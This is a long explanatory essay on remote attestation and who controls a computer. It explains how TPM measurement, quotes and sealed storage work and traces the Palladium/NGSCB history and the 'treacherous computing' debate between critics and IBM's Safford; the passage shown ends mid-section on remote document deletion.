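# Remote attestation and owner control: the disputes from Palladium to Web Environment Integrity, and what they imply for AI chips

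## How remote attestation works and where the owner stands

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what hardware and software it is running. The computer sends a statement signed with a cryptographic key that its owner cannot extract. A bank can ask for this statement before showing an account page, and a company can ask for it before letting a laptop onto its network. If the laptop's software has changed, the statement changes too, whether a virus or the owner changed the software. Disputes over who should control the statement have continued from Microsoft's Palladium project of 2002, through phones and web browsers, to AI chips.

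An attestation involves a device, a verifier and a relying party. The verifier checks the device's signed evidence and issues a verdict, and the relying party, such as a bank, acts on that verdict. A bank that checks the evidence itself is both verifier and relying party. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out these roles for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The owner is the person, company or state that possesses the device and decides what runs on it.

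On a PC, the signing is usually done by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and a record of what software has loaded. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes it as a passive part designed to add a dollar or less to the price of a PC. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the specification, *TPM 2.0 Library*, and the current version dates from March 2026.

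### From power-on to a verdict

Suppose the owner of a laptop wants to log in to a bank that demands attestation. The process begins when the laptop starts. Each piece of code measures the next before running it, so the firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and so on. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number computed from the whole program, which changes if even one bit of the program changes.

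Each measurement goes to the TPM, which folds it into a register by an operation called extension:

new register value = H(old register value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two numbers end to end. Software cannot write a value into the register directly, so a program that starts late can add to the record but cannot erase earlier entries.

A toy example with two-digit numbers shows the effect. The register starts at 00, and H joins two numbers into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The laptop loads four components twice, first with the original graphics driver and then with a changed one.

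| Component | Measurement | Register, original driver | Register, changed driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Bootloader | 17 | 43 | 43 |
| Graphics driver | 62 if original, 08 if changed | 94 | 40 |
| Login program | 25 | 16 | 48 |

The login program is identical in both runs, but the register ends at 16 in one and 48 in the other because every step after the driver's builds on the driver's result. Order also matters, so swapping the driver and bootloader in the original four-component sequence would give 92.

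Division by 97 makes a poor hash because anyone can work backwards. An owner with the changed driver could load one more program whose measurement was 66, and the register would return to 16. A real hash function has to make such a program impractical to find. TPM 1.2 required a hash function called SHA-1, in which cryptanalysts later found weaknesses. TPM 2.0 lets designers use a stronger one.

Nothing measures the first code that runs in the chain, so manufacturers have to write-protect it. If an owner or an intruder could replace that code, the replacement could send the TPM the measurements of approved programs while running others, because the TPM cannot inspect the laptop itself. As Birkholz and colleagues note, another component has to send it every value.

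With the record in place, the exchange with the bank runs as follows.

1. The laptop asks for the account page, and the bank replies with a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. Software on the laptop passes the nonce to the TPM and asks for a "quote". The TPM signs a message that contains the nonce and a hash of the register values.
3. The laptop sends back the quote, along with the register values and a log of the individual measurements.
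4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate that ties the signing key to a genuine chip. It then compares the measurements with a list of accepted ones, called reference values.
5. The verifier issues its verdict, and the bank grants access, limits it or refuses.

The log in step 3 isn't signed and doesn't need to be, as *TPM2 Quote*, a tutorial page on the command, explains. The verifier repeats the extensions listed in the log and checks whether they produce the signed result. In the toy example, if the owner edited the log to show the original driver, the listed extensions would produce 16, but the signed result would be 48.

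The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old quote. Without it, the owner could save a good quote on Monday, change the driver on Tuesday and send Monday's quote for the rest of the year. The nonce guarantees only that the signature is recent, and the laptop's state can change a moment later. A measurement also describes a program as it was when it loaded, so an attacker who takes over a running program doesn't change its measurement.

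Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to one or more relying parties. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The choice affects the owner's privacy, because a background check can expose the raw evidence to the bank, including firmware versions, while a passport might contain only confirmation that the device passed. In both models, the owner also depends on the organization that runs the verifier. If the verifier is offline, the laptop cannot get a result, even if nothing is wrong with its software.

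### What a matching hash establishes

A hash identifies a program but does not show whether the program is acceptable. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 analysis for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Seth Schoen noted that the certificates attestation produces can only distinguish one program from another and reveal changes. Whoever writes the list of reference values decides which programs are acceptable.

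If an owner fixes a security hole in the graphics driver, the fixed driver has a new hash, and the verifier will reject it unless that hash is on the list. The manufacturer's old, vulnerable driver passes as long as its hash stays on the list. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) defines attestation as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software "without unauthorized modifications". The definition doesn't specify whose authorization counts. Manufacturers typically supply the reference values, and whoever runs the verifier decides how to apply them.

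Sometimes that person is the owner. A company that checks its own laptops before admitting them to its own network is owner, verifier and relying party at once, and it uses attestation to detect intruders. In other uses, the protocol is the same but the owner is a potential attacker. One example from Birkholz and colleagues is a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside its products and wants to keep attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", from seeing how it works. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation.

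### Proving that the chip is real

A signature proves little unless the verifier knows that the signing key is in a real TPM. Otherwise, the owner could write a program that invents register values and signs them with its own key. To let verifiers rule this out, the chip's maker certifies an endorsement key unique to each chip, and trust in every other key the chip uses for attestation depends on it.

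Remote attestation fails without the maker's cooperation, even if the chip works perfectly. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), David Safford of IBM Research reported that IBM had never recorded the endorsement keys of the chips in its PCs, because no customer had asked it to. Those chips could still protect an owner's keys and files, he explained, but a stranger had no way to verify that they were genuine.

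A key unique to one chip also works as a serial number. If every quote could be traced to that key, a bank, a newspaper and an employer could pool their records and track one laptop. To prevent this, the TPM creates a fresh attestation key and an intermediary certifies it. The intermediary first checks the chip's endorsement certificate, then encrypts a secret that the TPM can recover only if it holds both the endorsement key and the fresh key. When the laptop returns the secret, the intermediary certifies that the fresh key belongs to a genuine TPM without identifying which one, and the bank sees only this second certificate.

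The intermediary can still connect the two keys. Safford answered that the owner chooses the intermediary and may use a different one for each identity. A later technique, direct anonymous attestation, lets a device show that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which member it is. These measures hide the laptop's identity but not its software, so the bank can still refuse the laptop for running the wrong driver, even without knowing whose it is.

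### Sealed storage

The same registers also make sealed storage possible, which is encryption that only the same device, running the same software, can undo. The TPM uses a sealed key only when the registers hold particular values. Microsoft's disk encryption product BitLocker works this way. If malware alters the bootloader, the register value changes and the TPM withholds the disk's key. In Schoen's example of a private diary, a worm that copied the encrypted file to another computer, or replaced the editing program with a doctored one, could not read the diary.

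The diary's author gains from sealing and loses nothing. But a music publisher's player can seal songs the same way, and then no other player on that laptop can open them, even one the owner prefers. Sealing can also replace the exchange of quotes. If a service supplies a key that works only while the laptop is in an approved state, each successful use of the key shows that the laptop is still in that state. The Trusted Computing Group calls this implicit attestation.

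### Four powers an owner might have

Standard designs let an owner run any software, switch attestation off, and refuse a particular request, but they do not let the owner give a false answer.

The design lets owners run any software. The laptop with the changed driver starts and works normally, and the TPM only records the change. Safford stressed that the chip neither executes nor blocks anything. Manufacturers can restrict software by other means, such as Secure Boot, in which the firmware checks the bootloader's signature before running it, but attestation does not depend on such restrictions.

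Owners could also disable an early TPM entirely in the firmware settings or block access to its endorsement key alone. On IBM's machines they could unplug the chip, which sat on a removable board. Most owners kept the factory setting. PCs with TPM 1.2 shipped with the chip off, and according to Osborn and Challener most of those chips were never turned on, because few people open their firmware menus. TPM 2.0 is on by default, so owners who never open those menus now leave it available for attestation.

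Refusal works case by case. An owner can answer an employer's request and decline the bank's.

The designers set out to prevent false answers. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must not be able to modify the part of the device that does the attesting or extract its keys, since either would allow forged evidence. A TPM also will not use an attestation key to sign outside text made up to look like a quote, so an owner cannot write a fictitious report and have the genuine key sign it.

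How well attestation resists tampering by the owner depends on the hardware. Safford wrote that the chips of 2002 offered no special resistance to an owner with laboratory equipment, because their purpose was to protect the owner's data from outsiders. Designers who expect a hostile owner have to defend against people who open the chip, disturb its power supply or read its radio emissions. An owner who extracted an attestation key could claim to be running any software until verifiers stopped accepting that key.

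Before attestation, owners could make their computers give false answers about what software they were running. Schoen recalls that some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and that customers with other browsers set them to identify as Internet Explorer. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away rival browsers, users got in the same way. Attestation would take away this ability, and Schoen proposed restoring it through a feature he named Owner Override.

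These powers belong to the device's owner, who is not always its user. An employee with a company laptop may have none of them. The company loses nothing by being unable to falsify the laptop's attestations if it is the only party requesting them.

### What refusal costs

Developers of the technology replied to such complaints that attestation is voluntary, since an owner can always decline. Schoen objected on economic grounds that owners would come under enormous pressure to attest once the services they needed began requesting it. In the standard architecture, Birkholz and colleagues write, the relying party by default does not believe a device is compliant until it gets a satisfactory result. An owner who declines on principle is therefore treated the same as one whose laptop has failed the check.

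How easily an owner can refuse attestation depends on who requires it, even though the chip and the owner's formal rights stay the same. If only one video service requires it, an owner who objects can use another. But if the bank, the employer and the tax office all do, refusing means giving up the account, the job and the online tax return, or buying a second device to satisfy them.

Whether a service gains by requiring attestation depends on how many customers it would lose. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, each worth $50 a year, and attestation would prevent $5,000 of fraud. If 400 customers cannot or will not attest and all of them leave, the shop loses $15,000 more than it saves. If only 20 leave, it comes out $4,000 ahead. It breaks even at 100 customers, or one in ten. Each service that starts requiring attestation makes refusing harder for owners. Some give in, which leaves the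 next service with fewer customers to lose and brings it closer to requiring attestation too. As long as many machines cannot attest at all, owners who would rather not attest benefit, because a shop that requires attestation would lose both groups.

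## Microsoft's Palladium and the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, 2002 to 2005

Palladium was Microsoft's plan to build sealed storage and remote attestation into ordinary Windows PCs. Microsoft announced it in June 2002, renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003, and meant to ship it with "Longhorn", the code name for Windows Vista. Only a small part of it reached Vista in 2006.

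Microsoft's engineers started from a weakness of large operating systems. England, Lampson and colleagues explained in *A Trusted Open Platform* that such systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, including device drivers from many sources, and that a single error can expose everything on the machine. Game consoles and set-top boxes reduce the danger by making it hard to run unauthorized software. Microsoft wanted comparable protection on a PC that could still run any software, so its engineers left Windows as it was and designed a much smaller operating system to run beside it.

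### The nexus and its agents

Microsoft (2003) described the design in a technical FAQ that July. The central component was the nexus, a small kernel that would run alongside Windows, not underneath it. Microsoft called the programs that would run on the nexus "nexus computing agents". A developer would write an agent for the sensitive part of an application, such as handling a password, and leave the rest in Windows.

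The plan also required a redesigned processor, chipset, graphics hardware and USB connections, plus a security chip to hold keys. Microsoft expected the next TPM, version 1.2, to serve as that chip. Version 1.1, which was already on sale, could not fill that role.

Together, the hardware and the nexus would give agents four protections. Process isolation reserved memory that no other program, including Windows, could read or alter. Sealed storage let an agent save data that only it, or programs it named, could open. A secure path protected keystrokes going to the agent and output going to the screen from spying software. Attestation let the agent prove its identity to another computer. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published in May, the Windows architect Bryan Willman compared attestation to notarization, which confirms who signed a document but not whether the document is any good.

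Peter Biddle, who had worked on the project since 1997 and later managed it, told a cryptography mailing list that the nexus could load days after Windows had booted (Biddle 2002, *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium*). The design treated the firmware, the drivers and Windows as untrusted, so the security chip measured only the nexus. The laptop with the changed graphics driver, which failed the bank's check in the earlier example, would have passed a check of the nexus alone.

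On privacy, Biddle explained that a service could therefore require a particular agent but could not refuse to serve an owner for running some other program, because it could not reliably find out. A TPM quote that covers the whole startup sequence reveals far more.

### One document from request to storage

England and colleagues set out three operations, Quote, Seal and Unseal. With these, a law firm's server could, for example, release a draft contract only to one specific viewing program that blocks copying and printing.

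The owner of the receiving PC starts the nexus, and the hardware hashes it and records the hash. The nexus then loads and hashes the viewer. England and colleagues call a program's hash its "code ID".

Next, the viewer creates a new public and private key pair. It passes the public key and a nonce from the server to Quote, which joins them to the viewer's code ID and signs the result. The chip attests to the identity of the nexus, and the nexus attests to the identity of the viewer, so the server can check both against its list. If the server accepts them, it encrypts the contract with the viewer's public key and sends it. Windows relays the encrypted contract but cannot read it, because the private key exists only in the viewer's isolated memory. The secure path then displays the contract on the screen, where a screen-capture program running in Windows cannot copy it.

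To keep the contract for later, the viewer calls Seal and names its own code ID as the one allowed to open the data. Seal encrypts the contract together with that code ID and the code ID of the program that called Seal. The encrypted file can be stored on an ordinary disk. The next day the viewer calls Unseal, which checks that nobody has altered the file, that it came from this machine, and that the caller has the right code ID. Unseal also reports which program sealed the data, so an attacker cannot trick the viewer into using a key the attacker chose.

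The owner can still modify the viewer, copy the file to another PC, or restart under a different nexus that permits debugging, but the contract will not open in any of these cases. Under the other nexus, for example, the debugger runs but Unseal returns an error.

Legitimate updates cause the same problem. If the viewer's publisher fixes one bug, the new version has an unrelated code ID and cannot open anything the old version sealed, so the old version has to transfer the data to it. For updates to the nexus itself, England and colleagues suggest that an administrator could type in the new version's hash, or the publisher could sign a statement identifying the new version. The old version would check that signature with a public key it already contains. Applications could use similar techniques.

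Moving sealed data to a new PC needs another such arrangement. In *Palladium summary?*, Hettinga (2002) circulated Seth Schoen's notes from a Microsoft briefing on the project, which Schoen offered only as his own impressions. He recorded three options: the data could never leave the PC, it could leave once a local user entered a password, or it could leave with a third party's consent. The software that sealed the data set the option. If the law firm's viewer used the first, the contract would be lost with the PC. Once the owner chose to run the viewer, its author controlled what the owner could do with the contract.

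### What Microsoft promised owners

Microsoft's central promise was that the user would always make the final decision about which nexus could run. The owner could approve a nexus by its hash and choose which security functions it could use, or leave the whole system off. Microsoft generally wrote "user", but in its most precise statements it gave the decision to the machine's owner, "whether an individual or enterprise".

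Developers would not need Microsoft's approval to write agents, or even have to notify it. Microsoft had been responding to the fear that only approved software would run since at least August 2002, when AARG!Anonymous (2002) circulated an earlier FAQ on the same mailing list in *New Palladium FAQ available*. The company reasoned that because the nexus and the chip took no part in starting Windows, they could not block Linux, a driver or an ordinary program. Anyone could also write a rival nexus, although Microsoft had not announced licensing terms and held patents on much of the design.

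Microsoft also promised to open the source code of the nexus and its supporting software to review. It said it would never voluntarily put a back door in a product and would "fiercely resist" any attempt to require one. It also said it did not plan to require that keys be deposited with the authorities, and it ruled out "policing functions" that would search for and delete unlicensed files.

Some of these assurances followed from the design. A nexus that starts after Windows cannot control whether Windows starts, and an outsider could have confirmed this from the published code. Other assurances depended on Microsoft's later conduct. Microsoft could have set prohibitive license terms for a rival nexus, and its promise never to add a back door voluntarily did not rule out adding one under a court order.

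None of the promises bound relying parties. An owner could write and run a new nexus, but the law firm's server could reject it. According to Schoen's notes, owners could decline to identify their nexus but, as with a TPM, could not lie about it. Biddle agreed that third parties would decide whether to accept the answer. Critics expected many of them to accept only Microsoft's nexus, which would have made the right to run another one of little use.

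### The system and the DRM built on it

In the FAQ, Microsoft defined DRM as systems that enforce policies on machines the publisher does not control, even if the owner accepts the policies and later tries to get around them. It insisted that NGSCB was not DRM. NGSCB supplied isolation and sealed storage, which a developer could use to build a DRM program, a password store or a medical records system. By Microsoft's definition, the law firm's viewer is a DRM program, though no film studio or record label is involved.

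For owners, this distinction meant in practice that restrictions would come only with new material. MP3 files and the programs that played them would keep working, because the nexus did not affect programs that did not use it. A publisher who wanted control would have to release songs in a format that only an approved agent could open. Microsoft argued that this was better than the closed players and phones then appearing, because any company or individual could build a protected format on a PC.

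The project had nevertheless grown out of DRM. Biddle had represented Microsoft in the industry groups that dealt with DVD copy protection, and according to Schoen he concluded that software alone could not enforce a policy on someone else's PC. He also concluded that "a blob is a blob", meaning that a film and a medical record are both strings of bits to a computer. Protecting a patient's record on an insurer's computer is therefore the same technical problem as protecting a studio's film on a customer's computer. If Biddle was right, Microsoft could not have built a tool that protected privacy but could not also be used for copy protection.

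The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, suspected a closer link. In *Microsoft Palladium*, it pointed to two patents that Microsoft received in December 2001 for a "digital rights management operating system" and suggested that they might be the blueprints for Palladium. Two of the inventors, Paul England and Butler Lampson, also co-wrote *A Trusted Open Platform*. But the designs differ in a way that matters to owners. The patented system refuses to load an untrusted program while protected content is in memory, or clears the content out first, whereas NGSCB would have let the program run and blocked its access to the memory holding the content.

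### Pseudonymous keys and the Pentium III serial number

Like a TPM's endorsement key, the key in each security chip would be unique and could identify the machine. EPIC used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents on Palladium from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The documents mentioned "unique machine identifiers", which EPIC warned could expose users' behavior to traffic analysis. EPIC compared the identifiers to the serial number in Intel's Pentium processors.

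That dispute dated from 1999, when Intel gave each new Pentium III a serial number that any program on the PC could potentially read. Privacy advocates worried that the number could be used to recognize the same machine anywhere online, even if its owner gave different names.

Microsoft replied that the chip's key, unlike a processor's serial number, would stay hidden from applications unless the owner consented. Owners also had no way to substitute another identity for the serial number, whereas the chip would let them obtain as many pseudonyms as they liked. These pseudonyms were fresh keys certified by an outside company, as with a TPM, and Microsoft expected software to use the chip's key mainly to obtain them. Owners could even certify their own keys, for people who already trusted them.

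Two smaller safeguards addressed less obvious ways to identify a PC. Each time the PC was powered up, the chip would perform an operation that might identify the machine only once, and software could not reset it. Seal would also mix random data into everything it encrypted. Without that data, sealing an empty file would always give the same result on one PC and a different result on every other, so a program could have used the result as a permanent identifier.

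The chip did contain an identifier, as EPIC said, but Microsoft was right that it would be much harder to read than Intel's. Microsoft acknowledged that the intermediary could still link each pseudonym to its machine. The cryptographer Adam Back objected that owners would have to trust such intermediaries not to track them or collude. Biddle answered him in 2002 that owners need not show the key to anyone they distrusted. That answer holds only if the bank accepts pseudonyms from an intermediary the owner trusts.

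### Attacks by the person who controls the machine

Microsoft said in the FAQ that the technology was "not designed to provide defenses against hardware-based attacks" by someone in control of the local machine. Microsoft designed it to protect software from other software. England and colleagues explained that tamper protection costs money and that most attacks on PC users come through software. They expected some governments and companies to buy hardened machines anyway.

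A skilled owner could therefore have beaten the system. Schoen described one method, replacing the PC's memory with memory that an outside circuit could read and change. If an owner went further and extracted the attestation key, then posted it on the internet, verifiers could stop accepting it. If the owner kept the extraction secret, England and colleagues saw no remedy except one outside the system, such as having a security officer inspect the hardware.

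The damage would also have stayed small because every chip had its own keys, so opening one PC would not have given anyone an easy way to open others with software. Only technically able owners kept the ability to give a false answer, one machine at a time.

How much this mattered depended on how many people received the protected file. Suppose one owner in 1,000 is able and willing to break a PC's protection. A contract sent to 20 PCs then has about a 2 percent chance of reaching such an owner, while a song sent to a million PCs reaches about 1,000 of them, any one of whom could put an unprotected copy on a file-sharing network. England and colleagues told entertainment distributors to assume that some recipients would get around the protection. The protection suited a company guarding documents on its own office PCs much better, and Biddle expected companies to be the first customers.

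### From demonstration to redesign

Microsoft demonstrated a working nexus at its hardware conference, WinHEC, in May 2003. "If we don't get hardware, I'm done," Biddle told Fisher (2003) in *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?*, and he said the same would be true if developers didn't write software for NGSCB. Manny Novoa, a security architect at Hewlett-Packard, expected manufacturers to sell PCs with and without NGSCB and let customers decide whether to pay extra.

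Outside analysts already had doubts. In June, Directions on Microsoft's *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003) forecast that NGSCB would miss Longhorn's release, then due in late 2005, and warned that hardware makers might balk because demand was uncertain. In *Palladium: Don't Fear the Nexus* (Bekker, 2003), Biddle himself said he expected a single-digit percentage of new PCs to support the system in its first year.

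Software companies had little incentive to write agents. If 5 percent of new PCs had the hardware, and people replaced a quarter of all PCs each year, about one user in 80 could run an agent at the end of the first year. To reach those users, a developer would have to split an existing application in two and rewrite the sensitive half. This work was necessary because Microsoft had designed the nexus to leave existing programs alone, which reassured owners but meant that those programs got no benefit from it.

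In early May 2004, during the next WinHEC, the trade magazine CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft executives had confirmed the project's cancellation. In the article, product manager Mario Juarez explained that customers and software partners did not want to rewrite their applications. Microsoft was meanwhile adopting a simpler protection called No Execute, which stops the processor from running code in parts of memory meant for data. The company could add support for it in a Windows XP service pack.

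On May 5 Juarez denied the cancellation, telling Naraine (2004), in *Microsoft: Full Steam Ahead for Palladium*, that the project was going "full steam ahead". eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004) also takes its title from his words. Yet he gave all three outlets nearly the same facts. Microsoft was reworking the technology so that existing applications could use it without being rewritten. A large British bank was interested but worried about changing its applications, and an American manufacturer wanted to authenticate remote employees with something that worked "out of the box". Microsoft had given up the 2003 architecture, which protected only purpose-built agents, but kept the project's name and aims. CRN treated this change as a cancellation, while Juarez called it a refinement.

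Later that month Cherry (2004), in *NGSCB: Back to the Drawing Board*, advised customers to leave the technology out of their plans until Microsoft published documentation and a new version. Microsoft promised an update by the end of 2004 but did not deliver one. At WinHEC in 2005, company officials confirmed to IT World Canada that they had postponed most of the system. Longhorn would support the TPM and include a feature called secure startup, which would protect data on lost laptops. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, called this "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan" and said the rest might follow over time.

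### Did protest kill it?

Many people believe that public protest stopped Palladium. Biddle, who had run the project and spent years answering its critics, gave that view strong support when he wrote in 2008 that negative perception had contributed more than anything else to the project's end.

The name change is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Microsoft dropped "Palladium" in January 2003, officially because another company held the trademark. The technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker said the more likely reason was that the name had picked up too many bad associations, many of them undeserved. Even if so, Microsoft may still have intended to keep the product. It demonstrated the nexus four months later and gave developers code to try that autumn.

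The reports from 2004 favor a different explanation. The bank and the manufacturer that Juarez described wanted the security but did not want to rewrite their software to get it. A year earlier, Directions on Microsoft had predicted the delay because of unresolved technical and political questions, and had identified weak demand as a threat to hardware support. Juarez spoke for Microsoft, and a complaint about rewriting software was less embarrassing to repeat than one about the company's motives. But his account is consistent with the design, which did require the rewriting, and with Microsoft's next step, an attempt to remove that requirement.

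Some of the critics' objections were also reasons for customers to hold back. Biddle told Fisher in 2003 that customers would not adopt the system "if they smell a whiff of lock-in", which was one of the critics' main charges. Other worries were purely practical. Lester John, who managed information security at the brokerage Fleet Securities, asked how a technician would move a hard drive from a broken PC to a new one. The criticism probably made companies more cautious about a product that was already hard to adopt. On this evidence, though, NGSCB would have been in serious trouble even without the protest, because it needed both new hardware and rewritten software and had few buyers for either.

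The outcome is also hard to call a victory for the critics, because Microsoft kept the security chip even though it dropped or postponed the nexus, the agents and the secure path to the user.

### What remains in Windows

Secure startup became BitLocker, the disk encryption that Microsoft released with Vista in November 2006. No outside party has to approve the PC's software before the disk will unlock. NGSCB ignored everything that ran before the nexus, but BitLocker, as Neodyme describes it, relies on TPM measurements of the startup sequence. A firmware update that would not have affected NGSCB can therefore affect BitLocker.

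Microsoft later released other parts of the plan separately. In 2005 Steve Ballmer, then its chief executive, said the company would build new virtualization technology on NGSCB's foundation. That technology became Hyper-V, which runs several isolated operating systems on one machine. Windows 8 added Measured Boot, which records the startup sequence in the TPM, and Windows 8.1 added a form of attestation for certificates.

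Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0 for installation, and its Home edition includes a version of the disk encryption. In 2003, Biddle had to persuade PC makers to add security hardware that their customers might not pay for. Manufacturers now have to include the chip to sell PCs with Windows 11, so each of those PCs has the hardware to sign an attestation, whether or not its owner wants one.

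## The "treacherous computing" critique and the industry's reply

Criticism of trusted computing, the industry's name for these technologies, began before Microsoft announced Palladium in June 2002 and spread quickly afterwards. The critics attacked both Palladium and the security chip specified by the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), the consortium that became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, called TCPA anticompetitive in a conference paper on June 20, shortly before the announcement, and posted the first draft of his *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) on June 26. Lucky Green, a campaigner for the public use of cryptography, published *Two additional TCPA/Palladium plays* (2002) the same day and spoke at the hacker conference DEF CON in August. In October Richard Stallman, the founder of the free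 software movement, gave the critique its best-known name in *Can you trust your computer?* (2002). He called the technology "treacherous computing" because he believed its purpose was to make computers disobey their owners.

David Safford of IBM Research answered Anderson and Green that October, after checking his statements on a PC that contained the chip. He wrote that the views were his own and that he was defending only TCPA, not Palladium or DRM.

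### Who controls the computer

Stallman began by asking whose orders a computer should follow. He expected publishers to write programs that controlled which other programs could run and who could read a document, using keys hidden from the owner. These programs would keep downloading new rules, and some functions would stop if the owner blocked the downloads. Studying a program before installing it would give little protection, because its publisher could change the rules once the owner depended on it.

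In version 1.0 of *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), Anderson wrote that the chip, which he nicknamed "Fritz", "takes charge" when the PC starts. In his account, it executed each component in turn, compared the hardware with an approved list and looked for software with revoked serial numbers. Owners could turn the system off but could not stop the serial number check. He concluded that the American government could shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs in a war by revoking his Windows licenses.

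Safford called this description of startup "completely false" and said the chip only received requests and returned responses. He found no approved list or revocation list in the specification or any product, though he granted that someone could create one, with or without the chip. AARG!Anonymous (2002) had made the same objection to Green's slides in August, in *USENIX Security TCPA/Palladium Panel Wednesday*. The post asked whether Green knew of a future revision or was inventing the lists to discourage companies from adopting them. Even Bill Arbaugh, a researcher who had criticized TCPA, later described the TPM in slides for the computing association USENIX as a passive device that acts only on command.

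Safford was right about the chip. He quoted version 1.0, and Anderson had rewritten most of those passages by version 1.1, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, published in August 2003. Version 1.1 describes the chip as "a passive monitoring component" that stores a hash of the machine's state and withholds keys if the hash is wrong. It also omits the passage about Saddam's PCs. Anderson attributed the difference to a change in the technology, writing that the "initial version" had supervised startup, but the chip Safford tested in 2002 was already passive.

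Anderson kept the lists in his account, however, and now assigned the checks to the nexus, Palladium's small separate kernel. Peter Biddle of Microsoft had contradicted this a year earlier, writing that Palladium let users decide whether software needed certification and had no certification master key.

Anderson made a better argument in the 2003 paper *Cryptography and Competition Policy*. He wrote that Microsoft could truthfully promise that the nexus would censor nothing, because applications would enforce the restrictions. A film studio would decide which players could receive its films, and an owner who altered an approved player would lose access to the films. Safford's corrections do not weaken this argument, which requires only sealed storage and attestation.

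The two sides were often answering different questions, as the cryptographer Adam Back pointed out in his reply to AARG!Anonymous, *USENIX Security TCPA/Palladium Panel Wednesday* (2002). He wrote that critics were discussing both the functions that companies had planned and whatever anyone could build once owners were locked out of the most privileged part of their machines. Safford compared the critics' statements with the specification, which could settle only the claims about planned functions.

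Green showed that Palladium could be used in ways Microsoft said it did not plan to use it. As he recounted in *Utilizing Palladium against software piracy* (2002), Biddle told a conference panel that Microsoft knew of no way to use Palladium to enforce software licenses and so would not do it. Green wrote up several methods overnight, and his patent agent filed an application for them the next day.

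### Protection from outsiders and from the owner

Safford considered DRM one of many possible uses of the chip. He thought DRM was "stupid", since it could never be effective and took away consumers' existing rights. But he argued that condemning the chip because it could support DRM was like banning encryption because terrorists could use it. He saw protecting people's own keys and files from viruses as the chip's obvious use.

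The chip's design supports Safford's argument. He called defending against the owner "a much harder problem" than defending against outsiders. TCPA's security evaluation left out resistance to physical tampering, and IBM mounted its version on a removable board. A designer whose main aim was to protect films from customers would hardly have made those choices. Anderson predicted that the chip would later move inside the main processor, where it would be harder to attack. Safford dismissed this as speculation, so his argument applies only to the 2002 chip.

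Anderson wrote that an owner with the right tools could read unencrypted data on the wires between the chip and the processor. Safford replied that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted. Both statements can be true, because the chip keeps its private keys but must send a file's unsealed encryption key to the processor, which decrypts the file.

In his essay, Stallman objected to the comparison with encryption. Someone who receives a document encrypted with GPG, a free encryption program, can decrypt it and then copy or forward it. A treacherous computing program would display the text but keep the unencrypted document from the reader. In later notes to *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he wrote that supporters' claims about beneficial uses were "often correct, just not important", because other technology could provide the same benefits.

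Safford's own account of the chip lends this some support. The chip grew out of an IBM chip that was basically a smartcard fixed to the motherboard, and a smartcard can protect a private key without recording what software is running. Sealing does need that record, but no remote party has to trust it. Safford wrote that owners needed a certificate only to prove to someone else that their chip was genuine, and that most applications didn't require this. The uses he defended therefore did not depend on remote attestation, the function that gave outsiders power over owners.

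### A law firm with a thousand clients

Anderson thought Microsoft would gain most from lock-in, which makes it expensive for customers to leave. A law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with OpenOffice, a free rival, has to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. Microsoft can raise its price up to the cost of switching, but the firm will leave if it charges more. A customer is therefore worth about as much to Microsoft as leaving would cost that customer.

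Suppose the firm has 100 staff and could switch for $50,000, so Microsoft can charge it up to $500 a person. Then suppose that over five years a thousand clients have sent the firm documents sealed to Microsoft's word processor. OpenOffice cannot open them, so the firm needs a signed digital certificate from each client before it can move the files. If each request takes $50 of staff time, the cost of leaving doubles to $100,000, and Microsoft can charge up to $1,000 a person. Anderson concluded that if switching became twice as hard, the value of Microsoft's software business should double.

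Some clients will refuse at any price, perhaps because they have fallen out with the firm. If 99 percent of the thousand clients agree, ten still refuse, and the firm has to keep Office to read their documents. If each client independently has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all thousand agree is about 1 in 23,000. Anderson noted that the firm might need the files for six years to defend itself against malpractice claims. He also asked what would happen if a client restricted a document to certain partners who then left or died.

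Green also pointed to a legal barrier. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, prohibits getting around copy protection. A programmer who made a rival word processor able to open protected Word files might therefore go to prison. Green cited Dmitry Sklyarov, who was arrested after DEF CON in 2001 for creating software that processed protected documents.

Safford did not address lock-in, although version 1.0 already contained the general argument. The law-firm example came later and is the strongest part of Anderson's case, because it requires no secret list and no misconduct by Microsoft. It does require a great many clients to seal their documents, and Anderson himself gave a reason to doubt they would. He wrote that governments had long experience with similar controls and found that they prevented more good things than bad. He expected companies to adopt only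 a few, such as making internal email unreadable after 90 days.

### Deleting documents from a distance

Green's argument about censorship started with expiring email. If a message is to expire after 30 days, the recipient's program needs the correct date. Owners can change a PC's clock, so the program would have to get the date from an internet server. That server could also send a list of documents that the program must no longer open. A court could order a document added to the list, or a software company could add every file made with an unlicensed copy of its program.

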